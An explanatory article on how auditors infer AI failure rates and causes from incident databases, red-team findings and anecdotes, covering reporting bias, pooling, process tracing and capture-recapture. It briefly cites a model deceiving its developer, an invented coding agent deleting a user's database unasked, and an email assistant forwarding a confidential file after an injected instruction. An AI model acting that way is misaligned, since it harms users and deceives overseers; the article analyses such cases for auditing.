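# Statistical and case-based inference from mixed evidence about AI failures

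## What reports and cases can tell an auditor

An auditor of an AI system checks, from outside the team that built it, whether the system behaves as its makers claim and what harm it does when it fails. Evidence of failure tends to reach an auditor in three forms. An incident report, which may be written by a journalist, user, company or public authority, records an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm. A red-team finding is a failure that testers produced by deliberately trying to make a system misbehave. A deployment anecdote is an unsystematic account of a failure in ordinary use, typically a user's post with a screenshot.

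Suppose an auditor receives three pieces of evidence about a company's customer-service chatbot in the same week. A newspaper reports that the chatbot gave a caller another customer's address. A security firm got it to reveal account details in 12 of 50 attempts. A user posted a screenshot in which it seems to reveal a stranger's order history. Someone must decide whether to demand a repair, withdraw the product or wait. The evidence might reflect one flaw, three separate flaws, or two flaws and a hoax.

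In statistical inference, the analyst pools records from different sources into one dataset and uses it to estimate rates and differences. In case-based inference, the analyst studies detailed evidence from one case or a few, mainly to learn what happened and why.

### How the evidence comes into being

Which events are recorded as incidents depends on the definition used. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, accepts alleged harms and near harms. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to report only "serious incidents", in which harm has occurred. California's law on frontier AI also covers some events that have not yet harmed anyone, such as a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises the risk of catastrophe. A leak that the chatbot's owner caught before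 anyone read it could enter the public database but fall outside the European duty to report.

Most AI failures never reach an incident database. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, describe a funnel with six filters. The harm must be detectable, and someone must recognise the AI system's part in it. A record must exist and survive, and it must reach a person who reports it. Then a database must pick up the report, and the report must fit the database's scope. The chance that a failure passes all six filters is its reporting probability. If seven in ten of the failures that reached each filter passed it (an invented figure), only about 12 in 100 would reach the database.

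The chance that a failure is recorded varies enormously. Mengesha and colleagues put near the top a chatbot whose shocking answer goes viral in the United States, and near the bottom a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. This produces selection bias, because the recorded cases differ systematically from the unrecorded ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, gives the example of emotional dependence, which builds up slowly and rarely produces an event that anyone could report. According to *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of failures by AI agents, vendors with mature disclosure programmes also become more visible in the records, so a tally of incidents can make them look worse than vendors that don't disclose their failures.

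Red-team testers choose the goal, write the attacks and count the attempts, so unlike journalists, they know the total number of attempts as well as the number of successes. But 12 successes in 50 attempts measures only how often that security firm's attacks worked. It does not estimate how often ordinary customers receive other people's data, because ordinary customers are not trying to extract it. Finding no failures in testing would not rule them out in deployment either. As Sidhu and colleagues point out, testers look for failures they anticipate, under controlled conditions, and deployment brings others.

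An auditor sees an anecdote because a user found something odd enough to post. The screenshot may leave out the earlier conversation, and nobody knows how many people saw the same thing and didn't post it. Mengesha and colleagues found that contributors to the AI Incident Database submit mainly news articles, but also legal filings and social media posts. A user's post can thus become an incident report without any new evidence.

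### Four questions for the same evidence

One genuine leak shows that the chatbot can leak data, however hard the testers had to work to produce it. The auditor's job is to check that the leak was genuine.

To estimate how often a system leaks, an auditor needs the number of reported leaks, the number of conversations in which a leak could have occurred, and some idea of how many leaks went unreported.

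Judging whether a product leaks more than a rival, or more than it did last year, can take less evidence than estimating how often it leaks, because errors that affect both sides of a comparison equally cancel out. The hard part is usually establishing whether the errors do affect both sides equally.

To explain why a system leaked information, one complete transcript may be more useful than a count of a thousand incidents. A transcript is the stored record of a system's inputs, outputs, actions and, where available, written reasoning. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) observe in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* that public databases contain only what somebody published or volunteered, while developers and deployers can collect comprehensive data on their own systems. An auditor with access only to public records may be able to prove only that a failure is possible.

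### From reports to rates

Statistical inference starts with a target quantity, the number the analyst wants to know about some population. Mengesha and colleagues suggest stating it as the number of harmful events per period among certain subjects with a certain opportunity for harm. For the chatbot, this might be the number of conversations per year in which it discloses the wrong customer's data, among customer conversations in which it can look up account data. The records in hand are the sample, and the opportunities for harm are the exposure. The unit of exposure matters because a chatbot whose users talk to it for hours may look bad per user and good per message. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) therefore treats exposure as part of the evaluation target rather than as a correction to make later.

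One identity connects what happened with what the auditor sees:

**expected reports = exposure × failure rate × reporting probability**

An invented example shows how badly a bare count can mislead.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | 1 million | 3 million |
| Failures per million uses | 10 | 5 |
| Failures | 10 | 15 |
| Reporting probability | 10% | 20% |
| Expected reports | 1 | 3 |

Reports triple although the failure rate has halved. The raw count of reports therefore gives a false impression of growing danger. Dividing by the number of uses gives one report per million in both years, which hides the improvement because the probability that a failure is reported has doubled. The number of failures did rise, from 10 to 15, and that may be the figure that matters to someone planning compensation. Chance also matters when the counts are this low. If failures and reports occur independently,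 three or more reports will still occur about 8% of the time when only one is expected.

More reports of the same kind would not separate the number of events from the reporting rate. *A Bayesian Model of Underreporting for Sexual Assault on College Campuses* (Bradshaw and Blei, 2024) explains why. Suppose the true number of events follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of independent events, with mean λ, and each event independently has probability *p* of being reported. The number of reports then follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ*p*, so an auditor can estimate only that product from the reports. An average of ten reports fits an average of 100 events with one in ten reported just as well as an average of 20 events with one in two reported.

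American colleges must publish the number of sexual assaults that students report to them, and Bradshaw and Blei assembled 11,369 yearly records from 1,973 institutions. Between 2014 and 2018 the total number of reports rose by nearly 50%, while the student population stayed close to 10.6 million. Exposure was therefore known and flat, but the rise could still have come from more assaults or more willingness to report them. Bradshaw and Blei used a national survey, which asks people about crimes whether or not they told the police, to set plausible ranges for both unknowns. The results suggest that reporting rates rose, but this conclusion depends on the survey because no complete count of assaults exists to check it against.

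Mengesha and colleagues note that for most types of AI harm, data on use either do not exist or are not public. They put more trust in trends than in levels. Under the identity, this makes sense if the reporting probability is the same in both periods, because it then drops out of the ratio between them, and the change in reports per use matches the change in the failure rate. A scandal or a new reporting law could quickly change that probability.

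### Exchangeability and three degrees of pooling

Records from several sources may not belong in one estimate, even if they are in the same dataset. Treating them alike assumes that they are exchangeable. This means that, given what the dataset records about the cases, their labels or order carry no further information, so one can stand in for another. Formally, the joint probability of the observations is the same under any permutation π, so *p*(*y*₁, …, *y*ₙ) = *p*(*y*_π(1), …, *y*_π(n)). An analyst can test this informally by imagining that the labels "news report" and "red-team attempt" were swapped on two records. If the swap would change what she expects of them, they are not exchangeable.

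Exchangeability often holds only within groups. *Conformal Bayesian Computation* (2021) gives the example of exam results, where students may be exchangeable within a school but not between schools. There are three ways to analyze such data, which differ in how much they let one group's data inform the estimate for another.

Suppose three firms use the same chatbot and the auditor reads a random sample of conversations from each. She finds 4 leaks in 40 conversations at firm A, 20 in 1,000 at firm B and 30 in 1,000 at firm C.

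- Complete pooling assumes a single rate for all three firms: 54 leaks in 2,040 conversations, or 2.6%.
- No pooling treats the firms as unrelated and gives 10%, 2% and 3%.
- Partial pooling estimates each firm's rate separately but assumes that the rates come from a common distribution. Suppose that experience with many other firms makes this distribution worth 100 extra conversations with 3 leaks. Firm A's estimate becomes 7 in 140, or 5%; firm B's becomes 2.1%, and firm C's stays at 3%.

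Firm A's alarming figure rested on 40 conversations, so partial pooling pulls it a long way towards the others, while the estimates from the two large samples hardly move. In practice the analyst estimates from the data how similar the groups are, as in a worked example for Stan, a programming language for statistical models. *A practical introduction to ODE modelling in Stan for biological systems* (2026) recommends complete pooling as a natural first option, because it has the fewest parameters and predicts new data more robustly than no pooling.

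That recommendation assumes that one process could have generated all the data, but news stories, attack attempts and screenshots come from processes with little in common. A 24% success rate for a security firm's attacks and a rate of one press report per million uses measure different quantities, and no choice of common distribution will change that. Partial pooling also does not remove selection bias. If every source over-represents dramatic failures, the common average will too.

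### What one case can show

*Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) argues that whether researchers can generalise from a single case depends on the case and how they chose it. One verified leak is enough to refute a vendor's claim that its chatbot never discloses customer data, just as one black swan refutes the claim that all swans are white.

A well-chosen case can support a general claim as well as refute one. Flyvbjerg describes an occupational medicine clinic that wanted to know whether organic solvents damaged workers' brains. The clinic chose a workplace that complied with all the safety rules instead of sampling workplaces at random. If brain damage turned up there, it was likely at less careful workplaces too. Flyvbjerg calls this a critical case. An auditor could likewise start with the deployment that has the tightest access controls.

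This inference depends on ranking the cases correctly, and Flyvbjerg admits he got one ranking wrong. He studied urban planning in the Danish city of Aalborg because rational planning was unusually strong there. If it gave way to political power in Aalborg, it would presumably give way anywhere in Denmark. Halfway through the study, he discovered that the local chamber of industry and commerce was also far stronger than those in other cities. Planning had faced exceptional resistance, so its defeat in Aalborg was much weaker evidence about other cities. Similarly, the chatbot with the tightest controls may attract the most determined attackers, which would make its failure weaker evidence that other chatbots would fail.

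The distinction between data-set and causal-process observations in *Toward a Pluralistic Vision of Methodology* (Brady, Collier and Seawright, 2006) is useful for asking why a failure happened. A data-set observation is a row in a table, containing one case's scores on every variable. A causal-process observation is a piece of information about context, process or mechanism that helps to show how a cause produced its effect, and it need not fit into a table.

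In the investigation of childbed fever, a single death suggested an explanation that death rates then tested. In the 1840s, women in one maternity clinic of the Vienna General Hospital died at more than two and a half times the rate of women in the hospital's other clinic. Medical students trained in the deadlier clinic and midwives in the other. In earlier years, when both groups had worked in both clinics, the death rates had hardly differed. This pattern implicated the students but did not show how they might be causing the deaths. Then a colleague of Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in the deadlier clinic, was pricked in the finger by a student's knife during an autopsy and died of the same disease that was killing the mothers. Students took part in autopsies, while midwives did not. In May 1847 Semmelweis made doctors and students disinfect their hands, and mortality in their clinic fell to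 the level of the other.

According to Brady and colleagues, the political scientist Nathaniel Beck objects that causal-process observations may help to explain a single event but contribute nothing to causal claims about general phenomena, which he regards as the main business of social science. His later article, *Causal Process "Observation"*, adds that the sound part of their advice amounts to ordinary good research design. His objection about general claims matters less to an auditor than to a political scientist, because an auditor often has to explain one event and prevent it from happening again. It matters again once she claims that her finding holds for other systems.

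Robert Yin, a methodologist of case studies, has a procedure for generalising from cases, called analytic generalisation, which the online evaluation guide BetterEvaluation reproduces. The investigator first shows how the findings bear on a theory, then applies the theory to other situations where similar events might occur, without making a claim about a population. Suppose an email assistant forwarded a confidential file because an incoming message contained an instruction to do so. The theory might be that any system which reads text from strangers, and can act with its user's permissions, is open to the same manipulation. That theory covers a coding agent that reads web pages, but not a chatbot that can only talk. *Inductive, analogical, and communicative generalization* stresses that Yin's method applies only to unstudied cases within the theory's scope. The theory does not predict how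 many of those cases will fail.

### Weighing a single trace

An investigator studying a single case, such as the July 2026 attack by AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, still has to choose between explanations. Process tracing tests rival explanations against the traces that each would have left. The weight of a trace is its likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the trace is under one explanation than under its rival.

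In an invented dispute, a user posts that a coding agent deleted his database without being told to. The rival explanation is that he ordered the deletion himself. Before looking at any evidence, the auditor gives the user's account a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4.

The post includes a screenshot in which the agent apologises profusely for the deletion. Suppose chatbots often apologise when a user accuses them, whether or not the accusation is true, so that the apology has a probability of 90% if the user is right and 60% if he is wrong. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5. The odds move from 1:4 to 1.5:4, and the probability that the user is right rises from 20% to about 27%.

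Then the auditor obtains the complete transcript, which contains the deletion command and no instruction that would explain it. She puts the probability of such a transcript at 80% if the user is right. If he is wrong, she puts it at 10%, because he might have edited the transcript or given the order elsewhere. The ratio is 8. The transcript alone would raise the probability that the user is right from 20% to 67%, and the transcript and the apology together raise it to 75%.

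Multiplying the ratios like this is valid only if the two traces are independent under each hypothesis, so two screenshots of one apology count as one piece of evidence. A missing log entry counts against the user only if the logging system would have recorded the deletion and kept the entry. The numbers are judgements, and writing them down does not make them accurate, but it lets a sceptic identify the one she disputes.

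### The vivid story and the false total

The best reason to pool cases is that a case usually reaches the auditor because something made it stand out. Suppose a system holds 100 million conversations a year and fails gravely once in a million. It will produce about 100 grave failures, each perhaps with a victim and a transcript, and anyone who read ten of them would think the system very dangerous. Ten cases from a rival with twice the failure rate would give the same impression, so the auditor needs to compare failure counts with exposure to tell the two systems apart. Pooling also requires the analyst to state a rule for which cases count, whereas an investigator who already knows the outcome can easily find causes that fit it. Flyvbjerg disputes this criticism of investigators because researchers who do intensive case studies typically report having to abandon their preconceptions, but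 those researchers are reporting on their own method. He agrees at the end of *Five Misunderstandings About Case-Study Research* that large samples are essential for learning how widespread a phenomenon is. Even an honest investigator's case file leaves out all the times when nothing went wrong, and *The Agent Incident Registry* notes that safeguards that hold seldom lead to a report.

Case researchers answer that a total means something only if its units are alike, and that somebody has to examine the units to find out. Brady and colleagues cite the political scientist Christopher Achen, who would rather get the causal pattern right for one subgroup than throw every group into a "statistical soup" and get them all wrong. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for chatbots that had encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, they found twelve full matches for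 2025. Six concerned individual people, three were reports of safety tests in which testers had elicited the dangerous answers, and three were composite stories about a wider pattern. The total of twelve is correct, but it combines reports too different to be counted as the same thing. Sidhu and colleagues list a related open problem, which is whether a recurring failure, or one model that harms people across many deployments, counts as one incident or many. A statistician can fairly reply that better categories would solve much of this, but someone will have to read the cases to define them.

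## Counting incidents in the AI Incident Database

A small group of editors does that reading at the AI Incident Database. Sean McGregor began building the database in late 2018. Aviation had long recorded its accidents and learned from them, but McGregor recalls in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (2026) that AI companies kept repeating the same mistakes because nobody had a shared record of what had gone wrong. The Partnership on AI, an industry-backed non-profit, supported the work at first, and McGregor and his colleagues later founded the Responsible AI Collaborative to run it. The database opened to the public in November 2020.

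The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology*, a note on the project's website, describes how the first records were collected. Sam Yoon, a research assistant, started with links that two earlier collectors had gathered, took search terms from them, ran Google searches and read the promising results on the first three pages. A failure covered only by a local paper and ranked below those pages had little chance of being included. Yoon also left out anything hypothetical, academic or harmless. According to the note, the collection should be treated as representative of "public incidents", not of all the incidents known to have occurred in the industry.

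### From a news story to a record

Most records now begin when a contributor reads an article and submits it through a web form. An editor decides whether someone could plausibly argue that an AI system had a part in a harm or near harm. If so, the editor attaches the article to an existing record or opens a new one. A new record includes a title, a description, a date and the names of the developer, the deployer (whoever put the system to use) and the people harmed. *From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) counted 962 incidents and 4,743 attached articles in March 2025. Some incidents had a single article, and one had 58.

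The AI Incident Database's definition of an incident covers "alleged" harm, and according to its editors' guide, the project does not independently rule on every factual claim. Incident 597 concerns fake nude images of female students that reportedly circulated at a New Jersey high school in 2023. Students and staff said they had seen the images in private chats, but nobody had recovered any, which hampered the police investigation. The case still counts as an incident, and it drew more attention than almost any other in the database.

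Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) point out in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that calling an AI system the cause of a harm means claiming that the harm would not have happened without it, which nobody can observe. Editors therefore ask only whether a system was implicated. Some of the missing facts are in a company's files, and others are lost because the system never logged them or somebody destroyed the logs. Researchers later apply classification schemes to the records. In one of these, the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, annotators must mark each technical cause as "known" or "potential" and save the passage and the reasoning behind the label. In 2024 this taxonomy covered 188 of the database's roughly 750 incidents.

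Repeated events are harder to handle, since a translation system that makes an offensive mistake for one user will make it for thousands. The editors proposed a category of "variants" for events that share the causes, system and type of harm of a known incident. Tesla crashes often have their own records even when the articles contain no technical detail to distinguish them. There is also a record for the American road-safety regulator's decision to investigate Tesla's Autopilot after more than a dozen fatal accidents, so the same crash may contribute to two records.

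Some stories don't divide clearly into separate incidents. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The database counts this as one incident, although Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that one could count each family separately. They also cannot say when it began or ended. A deepfake of Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, has its own record because journalists wrote about that one video. Journalists described Russian disinformation in Latin America as a single long campaign, so the editors had to treat it as one too. Adding up such records comes closer to counting news stories than to counting failures or victims.

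### Three collections of the same news

Two other public collections are similar to the AI Incident Database. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which relies mainly on software. The AIAAIC ("AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies") repository takes submissions from the public, as the AI Incident Database does. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, compared the AIAAIC repository with the AI Incident Database by studying their data and submitting an incident to each.

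| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | AIAAIC repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who finds the stories | Volunteers and editors | A news platform's software | Volunteers and editors |
| Who decides what counts | Human editors | Language models | Human reviewers |
| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm | Harm (an "incident") or plausible future harm (a "hazard") | Public disruption, loss, emergency or crisis, and controversies |
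| Size | 1,460 incidents (2026) | 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards (2026) | 905 entries (May 2024) |

The OECD monitor is more than six times the size of the AI Incident Database, partly because of how it counts incidents. The monitor groups articles on the same event within a rolling four-day window. Mengesha and colleagues note that newspapers often return to an incident months or years later, when a lawsuit or an analysis appears, which may create a new entry each time. The monitor also includes composite stories and reports of vulnerabilities that have harmed nobody.

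AIAAIC's definition requires that an event become public, so it excludes failures that companies keep quiet about. When Agarwal and Nene compared the data fields, AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database had only six in common: number, title, description, date, developer and deployer. AIAAIC has fields for country and sector, which the AI Incident Database lacked in that comparison, and the AI Incident Database names the people harmed. An analyst who pools the two databases loses most of the information she would need to check whether their records are exchangeable.

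### From 233 to 362

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, puts the AI Incident Database's total at 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The product of exposure, failure rate and reporting probability must therefore have grown by a factor of about 1.55. The changes in each row of this invented table would raise the count from 233 to roughly 362.

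| Scenario | Use | Failure rate | Reporting probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| People use AI more | × 1.55 | unchanged | unchanged |
| More failures get reported | unchanged | unchanged | × 1.55 |
| A little of both | × 1.25 | unchanged | × 1.25 |
| Use doubles while systems improve | × 2 | × 0.78 | unchanged |
| Use trebles, reporting improves, systems improve a lot | × 3 | × 0.43 | × 1.2 |

Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* attributes the rise to the broader presence of AI systems. That is plausible, but the article gives no figure for how much use grew. It also reports that the OECD monitor's count reached 435 in a single month at the start of 2026. The rise in both databases is weaker corroboration than it would be if they had separate sources, because both draw on news reports and growing interest in AI stories would raise both counts.

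The reporting probability also depends on a few people. By Agarwal and Nene's count, the seven most prolific submitters (counting all anonymous submissions as one submitter) had supplied more than 70% of all incidents in the AI Incident Database by May 2024, and one person, Daniel Atherton, had supplied 23%. If someone with a share that large had submitted twice as much, the total would have been 23% higher even if no more incidents had occurred. One prolific submitter told Richards and colleagues that the search for further articles on an incident stopped when new articles added no information or when time ran out.

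The difference of 129 between the two yearly totals is unlikely to be due to chance alone. If incidents entered the database independently, that difference would have a standard deviation of about 24. But incidents do not enter independently when one person submits dozens of them. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) also warns that the database continues to add incidents for past years, and the most recent year has had the least time for such additions. The inclusion criteria may change as well, because the AI Incident Database describes them as an adaptive and growing set of rules.

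So the figures are consistent with AI systems either failing more often or having become much safer.

### What drops out on the way

The funnel that Mengesha and colleagues describe removes some kinds of failure more than others. Harms that can't be seen in any one person's experience are lost first, at the detection stage. For example, YouTube's recommendation algorithm allegedly showed videos about election fraud disproportionately to viewers who already doubted the election's legitimacy. No individual viewer could have noticed this, because any harm lay in the difference between groups of viewers. The case is in the database as Incident 348 only because somebody compared the groups.

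The database misses harmful decisions that nobody attributes to AI because the people affected don't know a model was involved. A rejected job applicant, for example, knows about the rejection but may not know that a model was used. Attribution is difficult even for recorded incidents. Richards and colleagues looked at incidents in which people encountered an AI system only because they were doing something else, such as applying for a job or shopping. The developer was a third party in 25% of these incidents, and nobody could identify the developer in 32%.

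Some harms leave no lasting trace. Paeth and colleagues mention device logs that fail to capture a system's inputs and outputs, and logs that are corrupted or deleted. Organisations that keep poor records will therefore seem to have few incidents. The New Jersey case reached the database even though no images survived, because parents wrote letters, held meetings and talked to journalists. Victims whose parents are less organised may have no evidence to show a reporter.

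At the disclosure stage, someone who has a record must decide to pass it on. Cases of algorithmic bias often surface through litigation, so they go undisclosed when no victim can afford a lawyer. Governments may hold back incidents related to terrorism for reasons of national security. Reporting to the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC is voluntary, and neither rewards it.

Whether an incident is recorded then depends on what the contributors read. In May 2024 the *Guardian* was the largest source of articles in the AI Incident Database, with 143, followed by *The Verge* and the *New York Times*. Contributors use keyword alerts and machine translation to search more widely, but most submit what they happen to come across, and Richards and colleagues found that almost all the articles were in English. In AIAAIC, 47% of entries concerned the United States alone.

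The last filter is scope. AIAAIC has an entry for scientific journals publishing papers with introductions written by a chatbot. Agarwal and Nene judge that this would not meet the OECD's definition of an incident, because it caused none of the harms on the OECD's list. A flaw that could harm people but has not yet done so is an "issue" in the AI Incident Database and a "hazard" in the OECD monitor, so whether it appears in a total depends on which categories the analyst includes.

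Small differences at each stage multiply. Suppose a dramatic failure has a 90% chance of passing each of the six filters, and a slow, private one has a 50% chance. About 53% of the dramatic failures would reach the database, compared with 1.6% of the slow, private ones. Dramatic failures would be recorded at 34 times the rate, even though their chance of passing each filter is less than twice as high.

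### How far to trust the coding

Researchers who pool these records have to sort articles into categories. Richards and colleagues categorised all 962 incidents to learn who is harmed and who is held accountable. Members of the public who could not have avoided the system, for instance because they were walking down a street or crossing a border, suffered harm in 39% of incidents, and users in 35%. The developer and the deployer were the same organisation in almost 45% of incidents. Neither was known in 9.4%, and four-fifths of those incidents involved deepfakes.

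Since 2023 the database's editors have had a tag for articles containing an official response from a developer or deployer. Richards and colleagues read the 163 articles with the tag, which covered 48 incidents, and found that 97% did not meet the database's own definition. Only five were official, proactive statements. The others included quotations that journalists had obtained from spokespeople, and reactions from victims, parents and legislators. The editors had begun using the tag for any notable reaction.

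The kind of response tagged matters for the main finding that having an identifiable culprit does not bring more accountability. Incidents in which one organisation both developed and deployed the system make up 45% of the database but only 33% of those with tagged responses. Incidents with no known developer or deployer make up 9.4% of the database but 29% of those with responses. An unknown company cannot issue a statement, so the tags in that group record public outcry and demands for new laws, and the 33% and 29% measure different things. Richards and colleagues found this by reading the articles, as the column heading in the downloadable table does not show it.

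Richards and colleagues' close comparisons of individual cases are more persuasive. Microsoft published a blog post when its chatbot Tay began posting racist messages to users, but opened an official investigation within a month when another of its systems harmed an organisation. Two cases cannot establish a pattern, and Richards and colleagues call the evidence tentative. But the comparison holds the company constant, and an auditor could look for the same difference in response elsewhere.

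*Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, the study of incidents involving children, drew on all three collections, but 1,143 of its 1,331 cases came from the OECD monitor. Its overall percentages therefore mostly describe that one source. Two people coded each incident independently and then settled their disagreements. On a random sample of 150, the researchers measured how well the coders had agreed beforehand, using a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha:

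**α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)**

The measure is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. The coders reached 0.73 for the type of harm and 0.67 for the failure mode, or how the system or its surroundings went wrong. If coders assigning categories by chance would disagree on 75% of cases, a value of 0.67 means that these coders disagreed on about 25%, and so agreed on about 75% rather than 67%. By convention, values above 0.80 support firm conclusions, and those between 0.67 and 0.80 only tentative ones, so the study treats its results on failure modes as provisional. The coders agreed even less on whether a case carried a plausible worst-case risk, reaching 0.58 on a related measure, Cohen's kappa.

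The study's central claim is that failures in how people deployed, governed and supervised a system account for 779 of the 1,331 incidents, and technical failures of the model for 196. The coders had most trouble telling violations of social norms from breaches of regulation, and improper use from malicious use. Each pair falls within one of the study's broad groups, so confusing the two could change the order of categories within a group but not the group's total. The comparison between 779 and 196 is therefore more reliable than an alpha of 0.67 suggests. The news coverage is a more serious worry. Reporters can usually find out that a school used a product carelessly, but they can rarely examine a model, so technical causes may be missing from the articles the coders read.

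*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes a tracker, hosted by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), that uses a language model to classify incidents. A program sends the articles about each incident to Claude Sonnet, one of Anthropic's models, which summarises them and assigns risk categories. In a second request, the model rates the severity of each harm from the structured summary alone, because commentary in the original articles had contributed to misclassifications. The program stores a short justification for every decision so that readers can see where the model went wrong. In spot checks, around 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

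MIT now claims that the tracker's classifications match the consensus of human experts about as well as two experts' classifications match each other, and promises an article with the evidence. Given how often trained human coders disagreed about the children's cases, that may be a low standard. Errors matter most in rare categories. Suppose 20 of 1,000 records concern damage to infrastructure, and a classifier finds 18 of them but wrongly flags 5% of the other 980. The count would be 67, more than three times the true number. The tracker also uses the latest version of Claude Sonnet, so a change of model could look like a change in the incidents themselves unless someone reclassifies the old records too. Mylius calls the trends illustrative, which seems right.

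### Bounds, E-values and overlapping lists

Better coding cannot recover incidents that never reached the database. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) recommend two statistical methods for reasoning about missing cases in incident databases, but they have not tried either on real records.

One is to calculate bounds, an approach that the economist Charles Manski developed. The analyst gives up on a single answer and works out the range that the data allow under a stated assumption. Suppose people use chatbots A and B equally, and the database has twice as many incidents for A. The ratio of reports equals the ratio of failure rates times the ratio of reporting probabilities, so:

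**true ratio = 2 ÷ (A's reporting probability ÷ B's reporting probability)**

If either chatbot's failures could be up to three times as likely to be reported as the other's, the fraction in brackets lies between 1/3 and 3. The true ratio then lies between 2/3 and 6, so A might fail six times as often as B, or B might fail one and a half times as often as A. To show that A fails more often, the auditor needs either more than three times as many reports for A as for B or evidence that reporting differs by less than a factor of two.

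The result depends on the assumed factor of three. That may be reasonable for two consumer chatbots from large American companies, but it is surely too small for a chatbot and a credit-scoring model, given how quickly the filters multiply. The same method can put limits on the change in failure rate behind the rise from 233 to 362 incidents. If use and reporting together grew by a factor of between one and three, the change in the failure rate was between a 48% fall and a 55% rise.

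The E-value answers a different question, namely how strong a hidden common cause would have to be to explain an association away. Say that highly automated systems cause harm twice as often per deployment as systems with human review. For a risk ratio *RR*, the E-value is:

**E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)) = 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41**

Reckless management might explain both the automation and the harm. To explain the whole difference, it would have to be at least 3.41 times as common among the highly automated deployments and multiply the risk of harm by at least 3.41. If both figures were 2, a risk ratio of at least 1.5 would remain.

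The main problem with incident databases is which harms get recorded. The E-value instead addresses factors such as reckless management, which would change how often harm occurs. If journalists were twice as likely to report a harm from a fully automated system, the database would show a ratio of 2 even if the risks were equal. An auditor who quoted the E-value of 3.41 would therefore make the finding look much sturdier than it is. Calculating an E-value also requires a risk ratio, which depends on the number of deployments of each kind. Srivastava and Sah list such denominators among the data that researchers would still have to obtain.

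Capture-recapture is a method for directly estimating the number of missing incidents. Ecologists use it to estimate fish populations by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. Two databases can serve as the two catches. In an invented example, one database has 300 incidents, the other has 400, and 60 appear in both. The first database contains 15% of the second's incidents. If it also contains 15% of all incidents, the total is 300 ÷ 0.15, or 2,000. The two databases together list 640 different incidents, so 1,360 would be missing from both.

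The method assumes that appearing in one database does not make an incident more likely to appear in the other. AI incident databases badly violate this assumption because they draw on the same press coverage. For example, there might be 220 famous incidents, each with a 50% chance of entering each database, and about 11,000 obscure ones, each with a 1.7% chance of entering the first database and a 2.6% chance of entering the second. The expected result is again 300 records in the first, 400 in the second and 60 shared. The estimate would still be 2,000, even though there were more than 11,000 incidents. If incidents without press coverage can never enter either database, the method gives no information about them.

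Copying between databases lowers the estimate further. Agarwal and Nene's list of top submitters to the AI Incident Database includes AIAAIC, with 25 incidents. If 25 of the 60 shared records in the example had reached the larger database that way, only 35 matches would be independent, and the estimate would rise to about 3,200. Other errors raise the estimate. For example, an analyst who fails to recognise one event under two titles will find too few matches. Still, shared press coverage is probably the largest problem for news-based lists, so an auditor should usually read the result as a low estimate of the incidents that could have made the news. A database of hospital complaints or insurance claims would make a far better second sample than another collection of newspaper articles.

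### Rates and kinds of failure

In 2016 the safety researcher Carl Macrae made a general argument against counting incidents. As Richards and colleagues summarise it, accumulated reports typically reflect reporting behaviour more than how often things go wrong. The AI incident total supports his argument, because it depends on which stories editors at the *Guardian* choose to publish, on a four-day window in the OECD's software and on how much free time a few submitters have. None of the statistical corrections removes that dependence without outside information about reporting.

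Defenders of the databases can accept all of this and still find the records useful. Richards and colleagues compare documented cases that did or did not draw a response, and make no claims about AI incidents in general. One confirmed record is enough to show that a kind of failure happens. For example, the database includes a helpline chatbot that advised people with eating disorders to diet, and a developer of health chatbots can test for that failure without knowing how common it is. Bias in the collection matters little for this use, except that the list of kinds of failure will have gaps where incidents are least likely to reach the database, so an empty category is not evidence of safety.

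The word "confirmed" matters there because the editors accept allegations. A record by itself shows only that someone made a plausible claim in public, so an auditor who wants to rely on it has to check the sources. Mengesha and colleagues also defend the totals as reasonable lower bounds for most forms of harm, since so much goes unreported. That is convincing for harms like biased credit scoring, but less so where the press covers nearly every case, because duplicates and false allegations could then push the count above the true number.

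The records seldom show why a system failed. Richards and colleagues concede the complaint, made by critics they cite, that news articles contain too little technical detail for developers to avoid repeating a mistake. Macrae later identified 24 sources of risk from the published material on one fatal crash of an automated vehicle, but regulators had investigated that crash and published their findings. Most incidents in the database have had no such investigation.

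### What a common form would change

In 2025 the OECD proposed a common reporting framework for AI incidents to make cases comparable across sources. McGregor says that the framework built on earlier work by the AI Incident Database and prompted the standards bodies ETSI and ISO to start developing their own incident standards.

A shared form would help with several of the problems above. AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database could have far more than six fields in common, and analysts could match their records more reliably. If both used the same definition, a story about chatbot-written journal papers would count in both or in neither. The form could also record how much the system did without human approval, which Srivastava and Sah say most classification schemes for AI incidents leave out.

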